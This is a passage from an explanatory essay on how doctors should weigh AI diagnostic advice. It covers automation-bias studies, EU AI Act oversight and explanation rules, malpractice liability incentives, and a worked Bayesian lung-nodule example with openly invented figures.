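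A ranked list of diagnoses may not leave more room for the doctor's judgement than a single diagnosis does. Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses more often when these came first in a list than when they were given alone, though the errors in the two formats were on different cases.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties for *providers*, which develop AI systems, and *deployers*, which use them, such as hospitals. Among the systems it allows on the market, those it classes as *high-risk* face the strictest rules. An AI medical device is high-risk if it needs an independent assessment before sale. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to keep such devices in the high-risk class, settling a long dispute.

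Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Each system must come with instructions that cover its accuracy, its known risks and the arrangements for human oversight. The instructions must also describe any features that help explain the system's output, but only "where applicable", so Article 13 does not require a heat map or a list of reasons for every patient.

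Article 14 covers oversight. In the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, providers must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

Article 14 thus requires awareness of automation bias, which is easier to provide than protection from it. Doctors could read a warning in the manual and still follow wrong advice. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the awareness requirement would be difficult to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can't control, for example, how many scans a hospital gives each radiologist.

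The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in camera footage. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately confirm it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Article 14 does not require this for a diagnosis.

Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 86*, a person affected by a decision can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation comes too late to help the doctor avoid a mistake, but it can help the affected person challenge one.

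Most patients will not be able to use this right for a diagnosis. It covers only systems in Annex III, a list of high-risk uses such as hiring and policing, and excludes those that are high-risk solely because they are medical devices. A patient whose X-ray a model misread would therefore usually have no right to an explanation under Article 86. Annex III does include systems that classify emergency calls or triage emergency patients, so someone whose call such a system ranked as less urgent might have that right.

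### When the European rules apply

An amendment in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates.

| Rule | Systems covered | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14 | AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
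| Article 86 | Uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure | Apparently 2 August 2026 |

For a hospital's diagnostic software, the date is therefore normally 2 August 2028. Article 86 was originally due to take effect on the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) indicates that the amendment left that date unchanged except for provisions with their own dates. If Article 86 is already in force, people can ask for explanations more than a year before providers must supply the information that would help deployers provide those explanations.

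The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. It also lets the European Commission limit some of the Act's requirements for products, including medical devices, where existing product law protects people equally well. The duty to train staff is softer too, as organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

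### Does seeing the basis help people catch errors?

Both sets of rules assume that people are better able to notice when a recommendation is wrong if they can see its basis. This is most plausible when they can check that basis against something independent of the model. The successes in Fok and Weld's review fit this pattern. So do the child-welfare screeners, who were less likely to follow faulty scores, probably because they also had the caller's account.

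The evidence is weaker for ordinary explanations of hard diagnoses. Heat maps that exposed a model's bias did little to protect hospital clinicians from its advice, and radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about equally often with and without its reasoning. People also don't always review what they are given, and may rely on a summary of the basis for advice instead of doing the review it should make possible. Participants in the fact-checking experiment opened fewer source documents when they were given written reasons.

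Explanations might do more to stop people ignoring good advice. Hildt describes a randomised trial in Copenhagen in which a model listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests without giving reasons. The model recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers, and faster, but its alerts did not significantly increase the number they recognised. The dispatchers may have distrusted a system they could not question. But the model raised many false alarms, poor training may have played a part, and nobody studied why the dispatchers ignored it.

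Regulators still have reasons to keep the assumption. The FDA can interpret the fourth criterion, but only Congress can remove it. The criterion also gives the agency a way to decide which products need its attention, and inspecting a label is far easier than measuring how doctors will behave in thousands of clinics. In the AI Act, human oversight is meant to address risks that remain after the other requirements are applied, not to be the only safeguard. Supporters of explanations also value them for accountability and for discussing decisions with patients, and these benefits don't depend on catching errors.

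In a discussion paper from August 2026, the FDA considers whether patients are less able than professionals to judge the reliability of a model's output, and asks about generalists who use software in a specialist's field (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). It has good reason to ask, because inexperienced readers in the experiments were more likely than very experienced ones to accept false alarms. The discussion paper sets no new requirements, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

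### How liability can favour agreement

In the United States, a patient who sues a doctor for malpractice has to show that the doctor breached a duty of care and that the breach caused harm. Broadly, a doctor breaches that duty by doing less than a reasonably competent doctor would have done. If the hospital has kept the model's advice, a jury can compare the doctor's decision with that advice.

In a March 2026 study, 282 mock jurors considered the case of a radiologist who had missed an abnormality that an AI system had flagged. About 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, after the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. If half the jurors judged each version, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points. The jurors may have seen the extra reading as a sign of care, although the patient's outcome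 was the same.

A hospital could therefore have a legal reason to make its radiologists read scans before seeing the model's advice, even though experiments have found no clear gain in accuracy. The protection would be limited, since more than half of the jurors still found a breach. The record of the first reading could also count against a radiologist who was right at first but changed her answer to match wrong advice.

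Liability can push a doctor towards agreeing with a model. In the deferral example, a missed lung cancer counts as 20 units of harm and needless follow-up as 1, so the doctor should order follow-up whenever the chance of cancer is above 1/21, or 4.8%. Now suppose the model has flagged the nodule, and she expects a missed cancer to do her the equivalent of 50 units of harm because a lawyer could show that she had a warning. If she considers only her own risk, and needless follow-up still counts as 1, she would order follow-up whenever the chance is above 1/51, or 2.0%.

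She would then order follow-up to protect herself when she thinks a flagged nodule has a 3% chance of being cancer. In 100 such patients, this would avoid 60 units of harm from missed cancers but cause 97 units from needless follow-up. Her 3% estimate already takes the flag into account, so the legal risk makes her count the flag twice.

The radiologist may also feel pressure to agree when the model finds nothing. If agreeing would protect her in court and so reduce her loss from a missed cancer to 10 units, she would order follow-up only when the chance of cancer was above 1/11, or 9.1%. She would then dismiss nodules with a 6% chance of cancer that she should have followed up. These figures are invented, and the mock-juror results cover only the case in which the model was right and the radiologist was wrong. If juries also punished doctors for following bad advice, the pressure to agree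 would be weaker. Most experiments on reliance involve no threat of a lawsuit, so they can't show how strong this pressure is in practice.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in October 2026 some provider groups were lobbying the FDA to move responsibility for the safety and performance of generative AI devices to their developers, who the groups argue are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is convincing for a model's overall error rate, which a doctor can't measure, but less so for a mistake she could have found by looking at the scan again. The FDA also can't decide on its own who is liable, because malpractice claims fall mainly under state law, and a jury could still ask why the doctor overruled or followed the model.

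## A lung nodule worked through from first reading to decision

Suppose a CT scan shows a solid 9 mm nodule in a man's lung. His doctor has to use her own reading, a model's advice and the model's explanation to decide whether to order follow-up scans, take a needle biopsy or send him straight to surgery. The patient, the model and their numbers are invented for illustration. In his clinic, 20% of such nodules are cancer. This is realistic, since *Decision Making in Patients with Pulmonary Nodules* (Ost and Gould, 2012) reports that 6% to 28% of nodules between 5 and 10 mm in screening trials were malignant.

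The doctor follows eight steps, and experiments have tested only some of them.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. Record her own estimate | Experiments, with mixed results |
| 2. Establish what the model saw and did not see | Mainly theory |
| 3. Ask how the model performs on such cases | Theory, and tests showing that accuracy varies between groups |
| 4. Use the explanation to look for an error | Theory, while experiments with heat maps are discouraging |
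| 5. Update only by what is new | Theory |
| 6. Compare the result with the threshold for action | Theory |
| 7. Resolve any disagreement | One small experiment, and theory |
| 8. Record the reasons | Theory |

### Her own estimate

Before opening the model's result, she reads the scan, finds the nodule suspicious and writes down a 60% chance of cancer. Guidelines for nodules already recommend starting with such an estimate, according to *Physician Assessment of Pretest Probability of Malignancy and Adherence With Guidelines* (Tanner, Porter and colleagues, 2017), although an earlier study found that physicians did not follow them. Doctors seem to make this estimate reasonably well. Ost and Gould cite a comparison in which physicians' predictions did not differ significantly from those of a standard formula based on age, smoking, earlier cancer and the nodule's size, edge and position.

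Experiments on committing to an answer before seeing the model's have had mixed results, but if she doesn't write down her own number first, she can't later separate her evidence from the model's.

### What the model saw, and how it does on such nodules

The model received only this CT scan, not the man's smoking history, any earlier scan or the doctor's 60%. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026), a review, recommends asking which data a model receives. It points out that a test result used to train a model is not necessarily an input when doctors use the model. For instance, a lung model that learned from biopsy results still receives only the image. Some experimental evidence supports keeping the doctor's opinion out of the input, because several language models became less accurate when given doctors' notes with a wrong diagnosis.

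Next she needs to know how the model performs on small solid nodules in patients like hers. Even simple risk formulas work better for some nodules and patients than for others. *Navigating pulmonary nodules* (2026) explains that the Brock model, a widely used formula, works best for small nodules that are not fully solid, and less well for solid ones and in Asian populations, where tuberculosis is more common. The Mayo Clinic formula came from 419 patients whose nodules appeared on chest X-rays between 1984 and 1986. In *Evaluation of lung cancer probability models and guideline recommendations*, Pena, Kammer and colleagues (2026) tested these two formulas and two others on 1,518 patients in a setting where lung cancer was very common. A hospital with similar patients would want this kind of test before relying on a formula or a model.

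Equipment can also affect a model's accuracy. Li and Wang describe a model for thyroid cell samples whose score on a standard measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.978 with scanner images of 100 slides to 0.895 with smartphone images of the same slides.

Suppose the hospital has records of 100 small solid nodules that its doctors had called suspicious before seeing the model's advice. Sixty were cancer, and the model flagged 45 of them (75%). It also flagged 20 of the 40 harmless ones (50%). A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of 75/50 = 1.5. An all-clear has a ratio of 25/50 = 0.5, so it is weaker evidence against cancer than in the earlier set of 500 nodules, where the ratio was 0.25.

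### The explanation and the update

The model flags the man's nodule, and the bright patch on its heat map lies over it. The doctor finds no sign of an error and moves on. Seeing the patch in the right place does not raise her estimate of the chance of cancer, because the map would probably look much the same if the model had mistaken a scar for a cancer. Experiments give little reason to expect this check to help much, but it takes only a few seconds.

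She then multiplies her odds of 1.5 by 1.5 for what the flag adds to her own reading, which gives odds of 2.25, or a probability of 69%. If she had treated the model's reading as independent of hers, she would have reached 92%.

### The threshold for surgery

The doctor needs to weigh the harm each possible mistake would cause before she can act on a 69% chance of cancer. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two probability limits for such decisions. Below the *testing threshold*, she should neither test nor treat. Above the *test-treatment threshold*, she should treat without testing. Between the two, she should test and act on the result.

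To find the upper limit, she compares operating at once with taking a biopsy first. Let p be the chance of cancer. C is the cost of operating at once on a harmless nodule, which a biopsy would probably have prevented. B is the benefit of operating at once on a cancer, which a biopsy might miss. Operating at once is better if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

The two sides are equal when

p = C / (C + B)

If C is three times B, the threshold is 3 / (3 + 1) = 75%. The man's 69% leads to a biopsy, and the mistaken 92% would have led to surgery.

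The factor of three could arise as follows. A needless operation counts as 1 unit of harm. Operating on a cancer now, instead of leaving it to follow-up scans, counts as 3 units of benefit. The biopsy detects 90% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of harmless nodules. These are the results for 100 patients who each have a 69% chance of cancer, ignoring the biopsy's own risks.

| | Operate at once | Biopsy first |
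|---|---|---|
| Cancers removed | 69 | 62 |
| Cancers left to follow-up scans | 0 | 7 |
| Needless operations | 31 | 3 |

The biopsy prevents 28 needless operations, a benefit of 28 units, and leaves seven cancers to follow-up, a harm of 21 units. If 92 of the 100 had cancer, the biopsy would prevent only seven needless operations and leave nine cancers to follow-up, so operating at once would be better.

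A positive biopsy multiplies the man's odds of cancer by 9, raising the probability to 95%. A negative one divides the odds by 9, lowering the probability to 20%. The choice is then between surgery and follow-up scans. With these units, surgery is better if the probability of cancer is above 1 / (1 + 3) = 25%, so he has surgery if the biopsy is positive and follow-up scans if it is negative.

Both of Pauker and Kassirer's limits follow from the same 25% threshold. A negative biopsy lowers a probability of 75% to 25%, so above 75% even a negative result would not rule out surgery. A positive biopsy raises a probability of 3.6% to 25%, so below 3.6% even a positive result would not justify surgery. A text from the US National Academies states the general principle that a test is useful only if its result can move the probability across the treatment threshold.

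The principle applies to the model's advice too. A flag takes the doctor from her initial 60% to 69%, and an all-clear would take her to 43%. Both lie between the two limits, so the advice shouldn't change the next step for this man. If she gives a flag too much weight, though, she could send him to surgery without a biopsy. A flag should have changed the next step to surgery only if her own estimate had been between 67% and 75%.

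Biopsies also carry risks. Ost and Gould report that in studies of needle biopsy, the median rate of collapsed lung was 27%, and 5% of patients needed a chest tube. If these risks count as 0.05 units per patient, the range in which a biopsy is best shrinks to 5% to 71%, which still includes the man's 69%.

### Thresholds in real guidelines

Several published limits for surgery are lower than the invented 75%. The review *Pulmonary nodules* lists the American College of Chest Physicians (ACCP) limits for solid nodules larger than 8 mm.

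| | Follow-up scans alone | Surgery without a biopsy | The man at 69% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Below 3.6% | Above 75% | Biopsy |
| Ost and Gould | Below 5–10% | Above 60–70% | Borderline |
| ACCP | Below 5% | Above 65% | Surgery |
| *Navigating pulmonary nodules* | No single limit | Near 100% | Biopsy |

Other guidelines don't use a probability at this point. For an incidental solid nodule larger than 8 mm, the Fleischner Society, an international group of chest imaging specialists, suggests considering another CT scan after three months, a PET scan or a biopsy. CHEST Physician, a publication for lung specialists, suggests that these differences help explain why doctors often don't follow the guidelines.

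The limits are lower partly because surgery for a suspicious nodule can begin as a test. The surgeon removes a small wedge of lung, a pathologist examines it during the operation, and the surgeon usually takes out the whole lobe only if the nodule is cancer. According to Ost and Gould, about 0.5% of patients die after a wedge removal, compared with 1% to 4% after removal of a lobe. A needless operation is therefore less harmful than if every patient lost a lobe, which makes C smaller.

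Needle biopsies also miss more cancers in small nodules. Ost and Gould give a median sensitivity of 90% and a specificity close to 100%, but *First Experiences with Ultrasound-Guided Transthoracic Needle Biopsy of Small Pulmonary Nodules* reports that around 75% of CT-guided biopsies yield a diagnosis for nodules under 20 mm. If the biopsy missed a quarter of cancers and gave no false positives, C would be 1 unit and B would be 0.75. The threshold would drop to 57%, and the man should go straight to surgery.

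C is larger for a frail patient. Criteria from the American College of Radiology (ACR) rate biopsy as usually appropriate and surgery as usually not appropriate for patients with a growing solid nodule of 1 to 3 cm and a high risk of a poor surgical outcome.

Correcting for overlap changes the decision only if the threshold lies between the correct probability and the mistaken one. With the ACCP's limit of 65%, both 69% and 92% lead to surgery. The flag does change the decision, because her own estimate of 60% would have led to a biopsy. In a case this close, the man's wishes should probably count for more than a few percentage points. Ost and Gould note that the absolute difference in outcome between strategies may be small, and Lam (2026), in *Pulmonary nodule management*, argues that a plan must account for the patient's health, values and preferences. According to *The threshold model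 revisited*, the original threshold model did not explicitly include the decision-maker's values, so two patients with the same 69% probability may reasonably choose differently.

A PET scan, which shows how much sugar the nodule takes up, is another option. Ost and Gould prefer it as the first test when the chance of cancer is just below the surgical limit, because it is less risky than a needle biopsy. A positive scan has a likelihood ratio of about 5 and would raise the man's chance of cancer from 69% to 92%, this time because of new evidence. But PET is less sensitive for nodules smaller than 8 to 10 mm, and Lam warns that it gives many false positives where fungal and other lung infections are common.

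### Three changes to the case

| What the doctor learns | Odds of cancer | Chance of cancer | After a positive biopsy | After a negative biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 | 69% | 95% | 20% |
| The heat map lies on a blood vessel | 1.5 | 60% | 93% | 14% |
| An old scan shows no growth | 2.25 × 0.1 = 0.225 | 18% | 67% | 2% |
| The model calls the nodule harmless | 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 43% | 87% | 8% |

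**The heat map lies on a blood vessel.** Suppose the bright patch covers a vessel beside the nodule and not the nodule. If such vessels are as common near harmless nodules as near cancers, a flag that depends on one has a likelihood ratio of 1. The doctor sets the advice aside and returns to her own 60%. She shouldn't go lower just because the model flagged the nodule for a bad reason, since that isn't evidence that the nodule is harmless.

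Setting the advice aside assumes that the map is faithful. If it isn't, the flag may still deserve its usual weight, and the right figure may be 69%. She can't tell whether the map is faithful, but in this case both figures lead to a biopsy.

**An old scan shows no growth.** The doctor finds a CT scan from two years ago on which the nodule was the same size. Neither she nor the model had used it. Suppose two years without growth is ten times as common among harmless nodules as among cancers that look like this one. The ratio is then 0.1, and the chance of cancer falls from 69% to 18%. If she had started from the mistaken 92%, the same scan would have lowered her estimate only to 55%.

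Balekian and Gould (2012), in *The Lung Nodule That Refused To Grow*, call failure to review earlier images the most common avoidable error in managing nodules. In *Management and Outcomes of Pulmonary Nodules in a Real-World Setting*, 249 of 356 referred patients already had an earlier scan at their first visit, and 48 of the 249 had stable nodules. But the median gap between scans was five months, which is too short for the comparison to be very informative. If a 9 mm nodule is a cancer whose volume doubles every 400 days, it would have been about 8.2 mm wide five months ago and 5.9 mm two years ago. *Navigating pulmonary nodules* counts growth of 1.5 mm or more as significant, so only comparison with the two-year-old scan would show significant growth.

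At 18%, the calculation rules out surgery without a biopsy but still favours a biopsy over follow-up scans. Balekian and Gould, however, regard two years without change as very strong evidence that a solid nodule is benign, and recommend no further follow-up. The ratio would have to be about 0.02 to take the man from 69% to below 5%, so either the invented 0.1 is too high or their advice suits patients who start from a lower risk. Nodules that are not fully solid grow more slowly, so an unchanged scan is weaker evidence that they are benign.

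**The model calls the nodule harmless.** This result has a ratio of 0.5 and lowers the doctor's estimate from 60% to 43%. She can look at the scan again or ask a colleague to read it without seeing her answer or the model's, but the colleague will rely on many of the same features. A biopsy is more useful because it examines cells instead of the image. Lam recommends consulting a lung specialist whenever a decision about biopsy arises.

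If the second look changes her mind, she has to be careful not to count the model's advice twice. Suppose she now thinks the edge is smooth and lowers her estimate to 45%, partly because the model called the nodule harmless. Multiplying her new odds by 0.5 would count that advice again.

In the small experiment by Liu and Wu, reminders at the moment of disagreement raised accuracy, which gives some support for pausing at this point. The experiment did not compare ways of settling the disagreement.

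### What to write down

The doctor records her 60% estimate, the model's flag and version, the fact that it was given only one scan, the ratio she used and her reasons for choosing a biopsy.

Balekian and Gould point out that surgery on a benign nodule, or follow-up of one that proves to be cancer, may have been the right decision given what the doctor knew at the time. A reviewer can judge this only if the doctor wrote down what she knew. Her notes also provide the data for working out the ratio for future patients. In that calculation, the hospital should include nodules that were never biopsied but stayed unchanged for years. Li and Wang warn that datasets restricted to patients with every test result may leave out the low-risk nodules that matter most for avoiding biopsies.

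### Can doctors estimate these ratios?

One objection is that no doctor can do this at the bedside. She may be able to estimate the chance of cancer reasonably well, but she can't work out the ratio of 1.5 from experience. Even the radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues had told about the model's accuracy were bad at combining its predictions with their own.

Records only partly solve the problem. With the 100 past nodules in this example, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.1 to 2.1, so the man's chance of cancer could be from 62% to 76%. That range extends past the threshold for surgery. Small differences between doctors or scanners would add to the uncertainty.

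Reducing the model's score to a flag also discards information, because a score just above the cutoff is weaker evidence than a very high one. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that threshold calculations are biased towards too little testing when they treat a test result as only positive or negative.

A hospital could do the arithmetic for her and show, next to each flag, how often past nodules with the same pair of readings were cancer. Until it has enough records, a simpler rule would keep the most important parts of the procedure:

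- Decide on a view, and on how sure one must be to operate, before seeing the advice.
- If the model agrees after reading the same scan, do not let that alone move the patient from biopsy to surgery.
- If it disagrees, look again and seek evidence that neither has used, such as an old scan or a biopsy.

This rule leads to a biopsy in the original case, as the full calculation does, and also when the heat map lies on a vessel or the model calls the nodule harmless. No trial supports the rule, and it gives the model too little weight when the model is much more accurate than the doctor. Suppose that, among nodules the doctor finds suspicious, a newer model clears 80% of the harmless ones and only 1% of the cancers. If it cleared this nodule, her estimate of the chance of cancer should fall from 60% to less than 2%. A biopsy would no longer be worthwhile, but a doctor following the rule might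 still order one.
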